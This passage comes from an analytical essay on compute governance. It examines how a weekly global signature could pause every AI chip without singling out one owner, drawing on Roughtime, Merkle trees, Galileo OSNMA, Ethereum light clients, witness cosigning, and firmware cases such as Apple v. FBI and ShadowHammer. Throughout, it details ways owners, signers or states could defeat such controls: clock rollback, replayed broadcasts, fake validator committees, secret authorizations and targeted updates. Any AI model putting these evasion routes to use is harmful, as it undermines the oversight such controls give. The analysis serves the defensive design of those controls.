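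Ladd and Dansarie's Roughtime protocol is for devices that start without even a rough estimate of the time. The device sends a 32-byte nonce to a time server. The server returns the time, a margin of error in seconds and a signature that covers the nonce, which proves that the server produced the reply after the request. An owner could still hold the reply back for a month, so Ladd and Dansarie have the device reject replies that take longer than a set maximum. A chip can measure this delay with any working oscillator. If the owner cuts the power while the chip is waiting, the chip loses the nonce and the reply becomes useless.

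A time server could target a chip by sending it a false date. A future date would make the chip reject the current signature, and a past date would make it accept an old one and keep running during a pause. Roughtime clients query at least three servers in sequence, and the protocol requires that different parties run them. Each nonce after the first includes a hash of the previous reply, which proves the order of the replies. If the times contradict that order, the client has evidence that at least one server gave a wrong time, and it can send this evidence to whoever maintains the list of servers. The method can't detect a false date if all the servers give the same one.

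A scheme that used Roughtime only to restart clocks would keep most of the benefit of a global signature. The signers would still send everyone the same weekly message, and chips whose clocks had never stopped would not need the time servers. The signers should not control those servers, because they could then refuse to give the time to a rival's chips after a power cut. The IETF's steering group has approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental specification, and operators on the proto-roughtime mailing list have reported running public servers. Ladd and Dansarie say operational experience with the protocol is still needed, including with maintaining lists of trustworthy servers.

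A chip using a blockchain proof of the kind Buterin suggests would still need a clock. Without one, it can't distinguish the current blockchain from a month-old copy.

### One signature over everybody's nonces

Roughtime servers may have to answer a great many nonces, and signing each one separately would be slow. They instead use a Merkle tree, a structure that lets one signature cover any number of items. The same technique could cover the two billion licences a day in Petrie's example with a single signature, and it might seem to turn nonces into a global signature.

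If four chips have nonces A, B, C and D, the signers first hash each nonce. They join the hashes of A and B and hash the pair, do the same for C and D, and then hash the two results together. The final hash, called the root, depends on all four nonces, so changing any of them changes the root. The signers sign only the root.

The chip that sent C receives the signed root, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. It hashes its own nonce, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes the pair, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes again. If the final hash matches the signed root, the chip's nonce must have been in the tree when the signers signed. The hashes the chip receives with the root are called an inclusion proof. In Roughtime, the device also uses an index number to determine at each step whether its own hash goes on the left or the right.

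The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of chips that fit. Twenty-three levels have room for about 8.4 million chips and 24 levels for about 16.8 million, so a tree for 10 million chips needs 24. Roughtime's hashes are 32 bytes long, which gives a proof of

24 × 32 = 768 bytes.

Roughtime allows at most 32 hashes in a proof, enough for about 4.3 billion requests.

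The tree would also reduce the amount of data that leaves the data centre. A chip with a thousand security blocks could first combine their nonces into a ten-level tree and send out only the 32-byte root, instead of about 10 kB. Each block would later receive a proof of 34 hashes, ten for the chip's tree and 24 for the worldwide one. The circuits that built the chip's tree would not need to be trusted, because any wrong hash would make the proof fail. But the blocks would need extra circuitry to compute the hashes.

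The signers can still shut down a single chip by leaving its nonce out of the tree, even though they sign once and every chip checks the same root, as with a global signature. If they build the tree from only A, B and D and sign its root, three chips receive working proofs. The chip that sent C cannot get one, because finding a set of hashes that leads from C to the signed root is computationally infeasible. By choosing which nonces to include, the signers can produce all 2^N patterns of running and stopped chips. The root works like a list of the chips that may run, but it is less transparent than a published exclusion list because it does not reveal which chips are missing.

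Signers could promise to include every nonce that arrives. Keeping this promise would take fairly little work, because they wouldn't have to check that each nonce came from a real chip. If someone added a billion fake nonces to the 10 million real ones, the proof would grow from 24 hashes to 30, or 960 bytes. The signers would therefore have little excuse for asking applicants to identify themselves. Enforcing the promise is harder, because when an owner shows that its nonce is missing from the tree, the signers can answer that it arrived after the deadline. Someone would have to keep a trustworthy record of when each nonce arrived, and even then the owner would only have evidence of discrimination while its chips remained off.

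A Merkle tree makes using nonces far more efficient, but individual chips can still be targeted. It is better suited to providing chips with the time, because an owner can use another server if one refuses a request.

### One-way authentication by satellite

Satellite navigation receivers also have to check messages without replying to the sender. They calculate their position from signals that satellites broadcast to everyone, and an attacker with a transmitter can imitate those signals to give a false position. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, authenticates its data with a service called OSNMA, which the European Commission declared operational on 24 July 2025.

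The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* explains that the service adapts a protocol called TESLA. In TESLA, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short check code for each message, then broadcasts both. A little later, it broadcasts the key. A receiver that has stored the message and the code can then recompute the code and see whether it matches. Each key is linked to earlier ones by a one-way function, so the receiver can confirm that the new key is genuine.

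Delaying the release of the checking key makes it possible to use secret keys with an unlimited number of receivers. If all receivers had the key in advance, anyone who extracted it from one of them could forge messages to the rest. The same problem affects the backup blocks that Petrie proposes in case quantum computers break current public-key signatures, because those blocks share secret keys with the signers. Petrie recommends making any stored secrets unique to each block so that reading one doesn't unlock many. But a message made with a unique key works on only one block, so these blocks would not accept a global signature.

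Once the sender releases a TESLA key, anyone can forge a check code with it. The receiver therefore needs a clock to confirm that the message arrived before the release. GSC requires the receiver's clock to agree with Galileo's to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode. The receiver must also protect its stored cryptographic material from alteration, but does not have to keep it secret.

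Galileo's OSNMA service shows that one-way authentication can work worldwide without receivers identifying themselves. The satellites send the same authentication data to every receiver in range. The European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* reports that coverage is close to 100 percent, the service is free, and many receivers need only a software change. By OSNMA's first anniversary, manufacturers around the world were building it into commercial products, according to GSC's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

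OSNMA is good evidence that one-way distribution is practical, but it provides little evidence about whether a chip's clock can resist tampering by its owner. The owner of a navigation receiver wants an accurate position, and so has a reason to keep its clock right, while the owner of an AI chip may want the clock to be wrong. During a pause, an owner who could set back the chip's clock could play it a recording of an old broadcast. TESLA would provide no protection, because it assumes that the clock is right.

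An AI chip that checks one message a week can easily handle an ordinary public-key signature, so it would have no particular need for TESLA itself. TESLA's short check codes are attractive for navigation satellites because their signals have very little room.

Of these methods, checking a dated global signature against a protected clock is the best way to confirm that the signature is current while treating all chips equally. A counter in permanent memory should back up the clock, and independent time servers could reset the clock after a power failure. The table compares the methods, assuming every owner can obtain whatever the signers publish.

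| Method | Freshness | Hardware needed | Room for targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reply to each nonce | Strong: old replies fail, though idle chips can build up an allowance unless someone limits it | Random number generator and an outgoing channel | Full: signers can refuse any chip |
| Rising week number | Partial: stops reuse, but a stored chip keeps its unused weeks | Permanent memory that only counts up | None for signers if chips accept only the next number, but owners with advance notice can save permissions |
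| Dated message and trusted clock | Strong while the clock is correct | Protected clock, battery and a safe way to reset the time | None for signers, but time servers could target chips that need a reset |
| One signature over a Merkle tree of nonces | Strong: old proofs fail | Random number generator, outgoing channel and hashing circuit | Full: signers can leave out any nonce |
| TESLA broadcast, as in OSNMA | Strong while the clock is correct | Clock accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds in Galileo's version | None for the broadcaster if all chips apply the same check |

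## Keeping the signers from authorizing one party in secret

A protected clock does not prevent a secret authorization, in which the signers announce a pause but privately give one party, say a country's military, a valid signature for week 12. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, even the signer without military ties would have to take part, but a thief with copies of all three keys would need nobody's agreement. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) warn in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that hackers, criminals and spy agencies want the secret keys of important internet authorities to use unnoticed. The same groups would want keys that control the world's AI chips.

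### How much a leak would deter the signers

The favoured party has to guard its copy of the signature, since a leaked copy works on every compliant chip. The risk of a leak grows with the length of the pause. With a 2 percent chance of a leak each week, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65 percent.

A careful military could probably do better than 2 percent. It could load the signature from a single secured server, and the software that passes it to the chips would not need to display it, so perhaps a dozen people would ever have access. But the signature is only a few hundred bytes, which makes it much easier to smuggle out than the weights of a large model.

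A leaked signature would also help rivals only briefly, because it expires at the end of its week and dishonest signers can stop issuing new ones. Rivals who receive it on a Thursday gain three or four days of computing, which signers who cheated for an advantage might accept. Exposure would probably hurt the signers more, since every government would learn that the pause was false.

An insider who believes the pause is necessary might hesitate to publish a signature that could restart every AI chip during an emergency. The insider can avoid this dilemma by waiting a few days until week 12 is over. The week's signature then can't start a chip with a working clock, but it still proves that the signers authorized somebody. This safeguard still depends on a brave insider with access. It would be better if a private signature were useless to the party that received it.

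### Requiring evidence that the signature is public

The optional blockchain proof in Buterin's proposal would have this effect. If chips required proof of publication, which is evidence they can check that a signature is on record where anyone can read it, the military's private copy would not start any chips. The signers would first have to publish the same signature, and the military's rivals could then copy it. Buterin calls for a zero-knowledge proof but does not specify the blockchain or explain how a chip would check the proof.

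The public record has to contain the usable signature. If chips accepted proof that a hash of the signature was on the blockchain, the signers could publish the hash, which nobody can turn back into the signature, and give the signature itself to one party. They could do the same with an encrypted copy, which outsiders couldn't read. Chips should therefore accept a signature only if all of it is published unencrypted at one fixed place on the blockchain, so that everyone knows where to look.

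A blockchain is a growing series of blocks, each containing a batch of records, and many computers around the world keep copies of it. Every block has a header, a short summary that includes a hash of the block's contents. After the signers record their authorization in a block, anyone can construct an inclusion proof that connects the authorization to the header through a chain of hashes, like the one that links a nonce to a signed root. The chip checks these hashes and then has to establish that the header is genuine, which is harder because anyone can invent a block and calculate a correct header for it. A program that checks headers without storing the whole blockchain is called a light client.

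### How a light client checks Ethereum

On Ethereum, participants called validators deposit the currency ETH and vote on new blocks. Lion (2026) counts 901,505 active validators with deposits of 42.3 million ETH in *EIP-8390*, a draft proposal for changing Ethereum. In 2021 a light client could not check that many signatures, so Ethereum introduced a sync committee, a sample of 512 validators that changes about every 27.3 hours. A light client accepts a header if at least two-thirds of the committee, or 342 members, have signed it.

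In Ethereum's *Altair Light Client* specification, the client starts with the hash of one trusted block, which a chipmaker could install at the factory, and uses it to check a list of the current committee's public keys. Each committee later signs a header that commits to its successor's keys, and the client can't skip a committee. One committee's keys take up 24,624 bytes, according to the documentation for Nethereum, an Ethereum software library. A chip that checked once a week would process six or seven handovers, or about 150 to 170 kB of keys. A chip that had spent six months in a warehouse would process about 160, or 4 MB.

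A zero-knowledge proof can replace most of this data. It shows that a computation gave a certain result, and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. It can also keep some of the inputs hidden, though that isn't needed here. Lion reports that a single graphics processor can now prove the votes of the entire validator set in about 6.4 minutes, and that checking the proof takes milliseconds. The chip could then rely on all the validators instead of 512. It would presumably still need one trusted block to start from, since otherwise an attacker could invent a set of validators and prove how they had voted. The processor that makes the proof would also have to run without the global signature, or nobody could produce the proof needed to end a pause.

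### Attempts to deceive the chip

The favoured military controls all the data that reaches its own chips, so it could set up a private copy of Ethereum, record the authorization there and show the chips only that copy. It could produce blocks for this copy but not the validators' signatures. *Practical Light Clients for Committee-Based Blockchains* (2024) considers a similar situation, in which there may be no honest computer answering the client's requests. Its security goal is that the client either obtains the correct state of the blockchain or rejects what it receives. The military could also show its chips a genuine but outdated copy, but that would contain only old authorizations, which the chips would rule out using their clocks.

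One optional rule in Ethereum's specification would defeat this protection. To help light clients that appear stuck, the rule says that a client whose last confirmed header is more than about 27.3 hours old may adopt the best update it has received, even if only one committee member signed it. The owner of an AI chip could withhold normal updates until that time had passed, then supply a false one signed by a single validator. Chip designers would have to leave the rule out and accept that a long failure of the real network would stop the chips.

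A chip that has been offline for months is easier to deceive. It resumes from the last committee it accepted, whose members may since have withdrawn their deposits and left Ethereum. An attacker who collects 342 of their keys can sign a handover to a fake committee and then control what the chip accepts as Ethereum. *EIP-7657*, another draft proposal (Kissling, 2024), warns that a dishonest committee could take over the succession in this way. After the chip has been offline for six months, the attacker has about 160 committees to try and needs to corrupt only one.

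A long pause would leave most of the world's AI chips in this position unless their light clients stayed powered and connected. Designers could require a chip that had missed more than a few weeks of blocks to get a recent one from several independent organizations, much as Roughtime servers could reset its clock. The signers could not be among those organizations, because the check is meant to restrain them.

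Corrupting a current committee might also be possible. Ethereum identifies the next committee about a day in advance, and one company can run many validators, so a government might need to persuade far fewer than 342 parties. Committee members who sign a false header lose nothing, as Lion points out. Kissling proposed making them forfeit part of their deposits, but the proposal has stagnated and would put at most 512 × 32 = 16,384 ETH at risk, or about $33 million at an illustrative price of $2,000 per ETH. That is a small sum to a government that wanted to be the only one running large AI data centres. *Unconditionally Safe Light Client* (2024) describes the protection as weak even with such penalties, because the committee's deposits are a small fraction of all validators' deposits.

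If the proof covered all validators, the conspirators would need validators holding two-thirds of Ethereum's deposits. If they contradicted a block that the network had already made final, they could lose a third of all deposits, about 14 million ETH. But the network can punish contradictory votes only if somebody reports them, and the military would show the false votes only to its own chips. A zero-knowledge proof might even help the conspirators, since it can confirm that enough validators voted without including their signatures. The main protection is that the operators of hundreds of thousands of validators almost certainly could not all keep the secret, though three signers might.

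### When Ethereum changes its rules

Ethereum's regular upgrades are a more practical problem for a light client built into a chip's circuitry. Each committee signature covers a version number that changes with the upgrade, so the client needs the new number to check it. Upgrades can also move data within Ethereum's hash trees, which makes old inclusion checks fail. Parity's *Snowbridge* update shows this problem in a working bridge that carries assets between blockchains. The bridge's light client configuration included the positions of certain data, which the developers had to change for the Electra upgrade. Ethereum's *sync protocol* for the later Gloas upgrade changes the light client data again.

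*EIP-7495* (Kissling and Cayman, 2023) notes that replacing such a verifier may "require firmware updates for embedded devices". It proposes a data format in which positions stay the same from one upgrade to the next. *EIP-7688* (Kissling and Cayman, 2024) acknowledges that switching to this format would itself break existing verifiers once. That would include any verifiers in hardware wallets, the small devices that store cryptocurrency keys.

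Lion's proposal would abolish the sync committee and break every light client that relies on it. An AI chip with such a client in its circuits would never again receive a genuine header. The last committee it had accepted would have no real successor, so 342 of that committee's former members could still sign false headers that the chip would accept.

An Ethereum upgrade could also stop some chips and not others without anyone intending it. If chips made in 2026 and 2028 contained different verifiers, an upgrade in 2030 might stop only the older ones. A firmware update could repair them, but whoever signed the update could then change the acceptance rule. Ethereum is therefore a poor foundation for a check that has to stay the same for the life of a chip.

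### Public logs and independent witnesses

A log built only for this purpose could keep the same simple format for decades. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the usual design, called a transparency log. The operator can add entries to a public list but can't change or delete old ones without detection, and it regularly signs a snapshot of the whole list. A client accepts an entry only with an inclusion proof, which it can check without contacting the log. Google's Go Checksum Database already works this way. It records a hash of each version of software modules written in the Go programming language, and the command that downloads a module checks that its hash is in the log.

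Valsorda calls transparency logs useless without monitoring, since a bad entry does harm until somebody notices it. Monitoring the authorizations for AI chips would be easy because there would be only 52 entries a year, and any new entry during a pause would be suspicious. The entry would also be a working signature, so anyone whose chips had stopped could copy it to restart them.

However, the log's operator could conspire with the signers to show the military a list that contains the week 12 signature and show everyone else a list without it. Syta and colleagues propose preventing this with witness cosigning, in which a large group of independent organizations must sign each statement before clients accept it. If an attacker controls at most f witnesses and clients require f + 1 witness signatures, at least one honest witness has seen each statement that clients accept. The method works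 even if the attacker controls all of a client's communications, as the military does with its own chips. The chip only has to store the witnesses' public keys.

Syta and colleagues built a system called CoSi that combines the witnesses' signatures into one. Witness i has a secret number xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ, where G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out xᵢ from Xᵢ. To sign a statement S, each witness picks a new random secret vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = G^vᵢ to the authority. The authority multiplies all the Vᵢ together to get V, and hashes V with the statement to get a number c = H(V, S). Each witness answers with rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the authority adds up the answers to get r. The collective signature consists of c and r. A chip multiplies the public keys of the participating witnesses to get X and checks that

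H(G^r · X^c, S) = c.

The check succeeds because the secret keys cancel out, leaving G^r · X^c = V. Each witness must first prove that it has the secret key for its public key. Otherwise, a dishonest witness could construct a key that made someone else appear to have signed.

In tests with 8,192 simulated witnesses and a delay of 200 milliseconds between them, CoSi produced a signature in slightly over two seconds on average. The signature is less than 100 bytes if nearly all the witnesses take part. Otherwise it needs up to one extra bit per witness to record who was missing, for a total of about 1.1 kB.

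A weekly message doesn't need this speed, and a hundred well-chosen witnesses might be enough. The number of signatures that chips require matters more. If they require 67 of 100, the signers need 67 accomplices to hide an authorization, but any 34 witnesses can stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign. They couldn't use this refusal to single out a rival.

The same threshold prevents two conflicting versions of the log. Syta and colleagues' condition is 2f + 1 signatures from 3f + 1 witnesses, of whom at most f are dishonest. With f = 33, each version needs 67 signatures from 100 witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need 134, so at least 34 witnesses would have to sign both, and at least one of them would be honest and refuse.

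Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that current witnesses check whether a log has grown without changes to its earlier entries, but not what the entries contain. They can therefore approve a snapshot that includes an entry they have never read. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a set of design notes for a transparency log, describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker adds a malicious entry, honest witnesses sign the new snapshot, and the victim accepts it, while the people who monitor the log keep receiving an older snapshot. Nobody can later prove that the log or the witnesses misbehaved. A message on the Sigsum mailing list adds that if clients and monitors rely on entirely different witnesses, the log could show the two groups different lists indefinitely.

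The notes suggest adding a time to each snapshot so that monitors can reject old ones. Even a short delay matters for a weekly authorization, because hiding an entry for six days would leave the military as the only authorized party for nearly the whole week. Witnesses should therefore receive the complete signature and post it publicly before they cosign. Syta and colleagues likewise recommend that witnesses publish what they sign.

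Existing witness networks are too small for this job. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but Google's TrustFabric team operates all of them. According to the team's current page on Transparency.dev, its production witness is still in preparation. A much larger test may come from web browsers. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a new programme for website certificates in Chrome. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, explained that the programme would build public logging into how authorities issue these certificates. Chrome planned to accept applications from test cosigners starting in July 2026.

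An AI scheme would need witnesses in rival countries, and somebody would have to choose them. Syta and colleagues note that the group can't be open to everyone, because an attacker could enrol thousands of fake witnesses. They expect a list of witnesses to last at least three years before a software update replaces it. A list fixed in silicon would hold up better over time than an Ethereum verifier, because chips that require 67 of 100 signatures keep working until 34 witnesses have disappeared.

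### Signing devices that refuse to contradict an earlier message

Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies for a similar case, in which an approver secretly extends old firmware for its own data centres, whose chips cannot detect that a newer version exists. Requiring more approvers for an extension would help, but would bring back the risk of ransom demands. Remote reports of each chip's firmware version would miss any chips that the approver claimed to have lost. They also suggest locking each approver's private key inside a tamper-resistant processor. The processor would number or date everything it signed, keep a record, and refuse to sign a conflicting message. They leave the details to future research.

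This remedy needs one change to work for a global signature. Each signer's device should sign exactly one message for every week, either "run" or "pause", and the signer should publish it before the week starts. Signers normally begin a pause by signing nothing, so a secret "Week 12: run" wouldn't conflict with any earlier message. If the device works properly, a published "Week 12: pause" proves that it will never sign "Week 12: run". Under a 3-of-3 rule, one such "pause" message would prove that no valid authorization for the week can exist. Under a k-of-n rule, it would take n − k + 1 of them, which is also the number of refusals needed to stop the chips.

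Unlike a public log, this would give the world evidence that nobody has a secret authorization. But it fails if a copy of the key exists outside the device. Petrie's suggestion of keeping encrypted backups in several countries creates that risk, because someone could load a backup into a new device that has no record of what the old one signed. Each signer also has physical possession of its device and may have a national laboratory to help break it. The signers would have to break only one device each, whereas the owner of a secret data centre would have to defeat the protections on thousands of AI chips. The devices would be useful alongside witnesses but are too easy a target to replace them.

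### Keeping a published signature from one country

A hostile state might instead let the signers publish their authorization as usual but block it from reaching a rival, whose chips would then stop at the end of the week. This would be very difficult because the message is so small. Three ordinary 64-byte signatures and a short text take up about 200 bytes, and a collective witness signature adds about 100. Someone could read all 300 bytes over the telephone as 600 hexadecimal digits in about five minutes, or send them in three text messages, a printed barcode or a short radio broadcast. The attacker would have to block every channel for days, because the rival could distribute a single copy to all its data centres. The attack would fail against a country with embassies abroad or a few satellite dishes.

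Stronger checks make the message larger. Signatures that resist quantum computers are much longer, and three of the smallest size in the US standard ML-DSA would take about 7 kB. A week of sync committee keys takes at least 150 kB. That is too much to read over the telephone but fits easily on a memory card. The chip's ability to do the check offline matters more than the message's size. If the chip had to query a log server directly, whoever controlled its internet connection could block the query. Syta and colleagues give the example of an internet provider under an authoritarian state.

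Blocking the signature is more feasible against a single company or a remote site. A government could keep the signature from reaching a data centre on its own territory by surrounding the building, but cutting off the electricity would work just as well.

Signers who wanted to harm one country would do better to publish late. They could give their friends an advance copy and release the signature to everyone else minutes before the old one expired, so that slower recipients lost hours of computing. Proof of publication would make the advance copy useless until the release, but friends who had prepared would still restart first. Publishing each signature three days before its week begins would give everyone time to collect it, but a pause could then take up to ten days to stop every chip instead of seven.

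An attacker could also keep the signature out of the public record. *glamsterdam eip preferences*, an assessment of proposed Ethereum changes by the Ethereum software developer Sigma Prime, discusses possible censorship of transactions by the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks. It describes a proposed defence called FOCIL and the possibility that some states might oppose it. If enough of these companies excluded the signers' transaction, no chip could obtain proof of publication and all would stop. Such an attack could not single out one country, but it would let companies that nobody chose as signers pause every chip. Chips could accept proof from either of two independent logs to reduce this danger, but then dishonest signers would need to corrupt only the weaker one.

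## Whether firmware updates allow selective shutdown

All of these protections assume that a chip still follows the acceptance rule it had when inspectors examined it. An update could change that rule later. The argument that updates undermine a global signature has three premises:

1. The acceptance rule is a program that runs on the chip.
2. Somebody can replace the chip's programs after the sale, usually because manufacturers need to correct mistakes.
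3. A replacement program can accept or reject any message, and can do so on some chips and not others.

If all three are true, a scheme is only as non-discriminating as its process for approving updates.

In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware prevents an owner from changing it. If a manufacturer built Buterin's scheme this way, with the public keys of three international bodies, chips would require all three signatures each week. But the manufacturer could release firmware with three different keys or with no check at all, so the weekly signatures would offer no more protection than the manufacturer's one signature on the firmware. Petrie warns that someone could steal the manufacturer's key or get an employee to add a backdoor.

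A design can escape the argument by building the acceptance rule into circuitry or memory that nobody can rewrite. An update then can't exempt the signers' own chips during a pause, since those chips still need a valid signature whatever other firmware they run. But an update could still stop a rival's chips when there is no pause, because a chip needs much more than the acceptance rule to work. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each Nvidia AI chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which have access to everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. Network cards and server management modules also have processors, which may come from other manufacturers. Hostile firmware on any of these processors could stop a chip from working even if it has a valid signature.

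The owner of an exempted chip will gladly install the update that exempts it, but a rival will not knowingly install one that disables its chips, so the attacker has to hide the hostile code in a useful update or force the rival to install it. *Technical Options* describes a way to force updates, intended to keep everyone on the current rules. Each licence would state a minimum firmware version, and chips with older firmware would stop working.

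A global signature could do the same if it read "Week 12: run, firmware version 7 or later". But the firmware version is part of a chip's state, so a chip that acted on this message would not meet the definition of non-discrimination. Its owner would also have to install whatever firmware the approvers released. A non-discriminating chip should therefore reject such messages, even though owners could then keep old firmware with known flaws indefinitely.

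### An update for a single device

The United States government has already tried to obtain signed software that would work on only one device. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI seized an iPhone that one of the attackers had used but could not read its encrypted contents. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the function that could erase the phone's data, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay the software added between attempts.

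The order suggested that Apple could do this with a signed software file that ran from the phone's temporary memory and left the installed operating system unchanged. Apple would code the file with the phone's unique identifier, so the file would load and run only on that phone.

The government needed Apple because iPhones are designed to load only software that Apple has signed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* describes Apple as having the "exclusive technical means" to help. In *Tim Cook Emails Apple Employees*, Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told staff that writing the software was certainly possible but too dangerous.

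Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) argued that the technique could be used again on any number of devices. The FBI could not have reused the finished file without Apple's help, because changing the identifier in it would have invalidated Apple's signature. But Apple could have signed a version for another phone with little extra work, and Cook wrote that law enforcement agents had hundreds more iPhones they wanted unlocked. The FBI eventually dropped the case, according to *Apple v. FBI*, a page by EPIC, a privacy organization that supported Apple in court.

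The identifier was meant as a safeguard, to stop the software from unlocking other people's phones. In a scheme for AI chips, the same feature would make selective shutdown easier, because a government could have one owner's chips disabled without risking its own. The order shows that signed software can be as selective as a per-device licence, and that a government can pressure whoever holds the signing key to sign such software. It is weaker evidence that the pressure works, since Apple refused. But Apple saw the order as a threat to its own customers' privacy, and a chipmaker might resist less if the target were a foreign military.

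Apple also routinely uses device-specific signatures. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that a device sends Apple's authorization server the hashes of the software it wants to install, a nonce and its chip's unique number. If Apple still permits that version, the server adds the chip's number to the hashes and signs the result. The device checks that the signature covers its own number. This lets Apple stop people from installing old versions with known flaws or copying them from one device to another. Apple could also refuse an update to any one device.

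An AI chipmaker could get most of this protection without identifying anyone. Petrie's design uses rollback protection, in which each chip stores the lowest firmware version it may load and can only raise that number. The same signed file then works on every chip of the same model.

In CIO Africa's *Apple ordered to assist in unlocking iPhone used by San Bernardino attacker*, Kevin Bankston of the think tank New America warned that the legal power used to order Apple's help could probably also force other companies to secretly install malicious software through automatic updates. Two years later, attackers used that method without any court order.

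### An update that looks for its targets

In January 2019, researchers at the security company Kaspersky (2019) discovered malicious code in ASUS Live Update, a program that ASUS installs on its computers to update their software. The attackers had altered an old version of the program and signed it with genuine ASUS certificates, and ASUS's servers distributed it between at least June and November 2018. Kaspersky estimated that the attack, which it named ShadowHammer, might have affected more than a million users.

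The attackers were targeting only a few hundred computers. The code read the MAC addresses of the computer's network adapters, hashed each one and compared the results with a built-in table. If it found a match, it downloaded a second program from the attackers' server. Otherwise it only wrote a small file containing dates a week ahead. Kaspersky collected 230 samples, with tables of between 8 and 307 entries, and extracted more than 600 addresses from them. Some entries combined two addresses, because certain virtual network adapters have the same address on every computer, and matching that address alone would have infected the wrong computers.

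The attack went undetected for months because it did so little on most machines. Kaspersky found the code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users, where it had run without visible effect. Some people did become suspicious. In June 2018, one posted a screenshot on Reddit of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. In September, another asked about a similar update, and ASUS suggested a virus scan.

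A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed exactly that file, but not what the program does or whether the company knew about it. An update sent to every AI chip could still target some of them, as a weekly message with an exclusion list could. It could include a table of hashed serial numbers and stop the listed chips on a chosen date. If it targeted 600 of a million chips, an inspector who tested 100 at random would have about a 6 percent chance of including one. Even if the sample included one, a test before the chosen date would probably find nothing.

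Reading an update's code is a better way to detect targeting than testing the chips, because a table of hashes is difficult to explain innocently. The table may still hide who the targets are. Kaspersky could recover all the MAC addresses behind the hashes because a MAC address has only 48 bits, half of which identify the manufacturer, so a computer can try the likely values. If chips had long random serial numbers, reviewers could see that an update had targets but not name them. The victims could find out by hashing their own chips' serial numbers.

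ShadowHammer's purpose was to install more malware on selected computers, and Kaspersky didn't establish what the attackers ultimately wanted. The attack is good evidence that a signed update can target particular computers, but not that anyone has used one for a mass shutdown. Firmware keys for AI chips might also be better protected than the one used in ShadowHammer. Genuine ASUS updates used a different certificate with stricter requirements, and Kaspersky believes the attackers couldn't access the device that signed with it.

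ASUS had used the two compromised certificates to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, so revoking them would have been difficult. A month after Kaspersky's report, the company was still signing new software with one of them. A chipmaker in the same position would have to re-sign its legitimate firmware with a new key and deliver it to every owner before chips could safely reject the old key.

### Discrimination without a list of targets

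Aarne and Petrie worry about an update that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state, which reviewers would miss if they only searched the code for serial numbers. Suppose most of that state's data centres use chips with an unusual memory design, and an update halves the speed of this design to prevent overheating. The code would not name a country, so to recognize the discrimination, a reviewer would need to know who had bought the chips and whether they really overheat. The definition of non-discrimination does not rule out such an update either, because it only distinguishes "run" from "stop", and a chip slowed to one percent of its normal speed is still running.

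Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might selectively shut down another state's chips because of political disagreements, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. They add that some might welcome letting a large majority restrain one state, since this could prevent that state from accumulating too much power. States might agree to such a system if they were unsure enough about who the target would be.

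A manufacturer could also harm one group by withholding an update from it. If the manufacturer fixed a serious flaw for every customer except those in one country, the chips in that country would keep running but remain open to attack. Publishing the fix elsewhere would help attackers, who could compare the old and new firmware to locate the flaw. They would still need a way to reach the vulnerable chips, which makes this less reliable than an off-switch. But if the weekly message required the latest firmware, withholding the update would stop the chips without an attack.

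Withholding an update works only if each device needs its own authorization, as Apple's devices do. If one signed file works on every chip of a model, the excluded country needs only one copy, which it could get from almost any foreign data centre. A global signature can therefore prevent selective shutdown only if updates are global too. An update file would be much larger than a 300-byte weekly message, but it would still fit on a memory card.

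A flaw in the off-switch reverses the incentives, because a group that never received the fix could exploit the flaw to keep its chips running during a pause. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar trick in which a state secretly delays installing stricter firmware until everyone else has installed it, so that it alone can break the new rules.

### Fixing the rule in hardware

Putting the acceptance rule in read-only memory or circuitry prevents anyone from replacing it, but also from repairing it. For example, the first code an iPhone runs at startup is in read-only memory on the processor, and it begins the chain of checks that keeps out unauthorized software. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, reports that a flaw in this code lets an attacker run any program on devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, and that no firmware update can correct it. The Hacker News'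 *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) describes another such flaw in the next two generations of chips.

Both attacks require access to the device, so they are less of a danger to phone users who keep their phones with them. The owner of an AI chip, however, always has access and may be the attacker. A government that found a flaw in a fixed acceptance rule could keep it secret until a pause, then run its own chips without any signer's authorization while everyone else's were off. No update could fix the flaw, so it would last until the affected chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

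The acceptance rule requires checking only a few signatures, a date and a fixed text, which takes much less code than starting a phone. Independent engineers could therefore examine the whole design and perhaps prove mathematically that it follows the rule. Such a proof would not cover physical attacks.

Fixing the signers' public keys also means that a lost or stolen key can't be replaced. Under a 3-of-3 rule, if one of the three bodies lost its key and all the backups, every chip would stop permanently. If a thief copied a key, chips would go on accepting signatures made with it. To permit replacements, the fixed rule could let each signer name a new key in a message signed with the old one. But dishonest signers could then divide the chips into groups by giving one country's owners a different replacement key from everyone else's. Chips should therefore accept a replacement key only with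 the same proof of publication that they require for the weekly signature.

### Requiring several parties to approve updates

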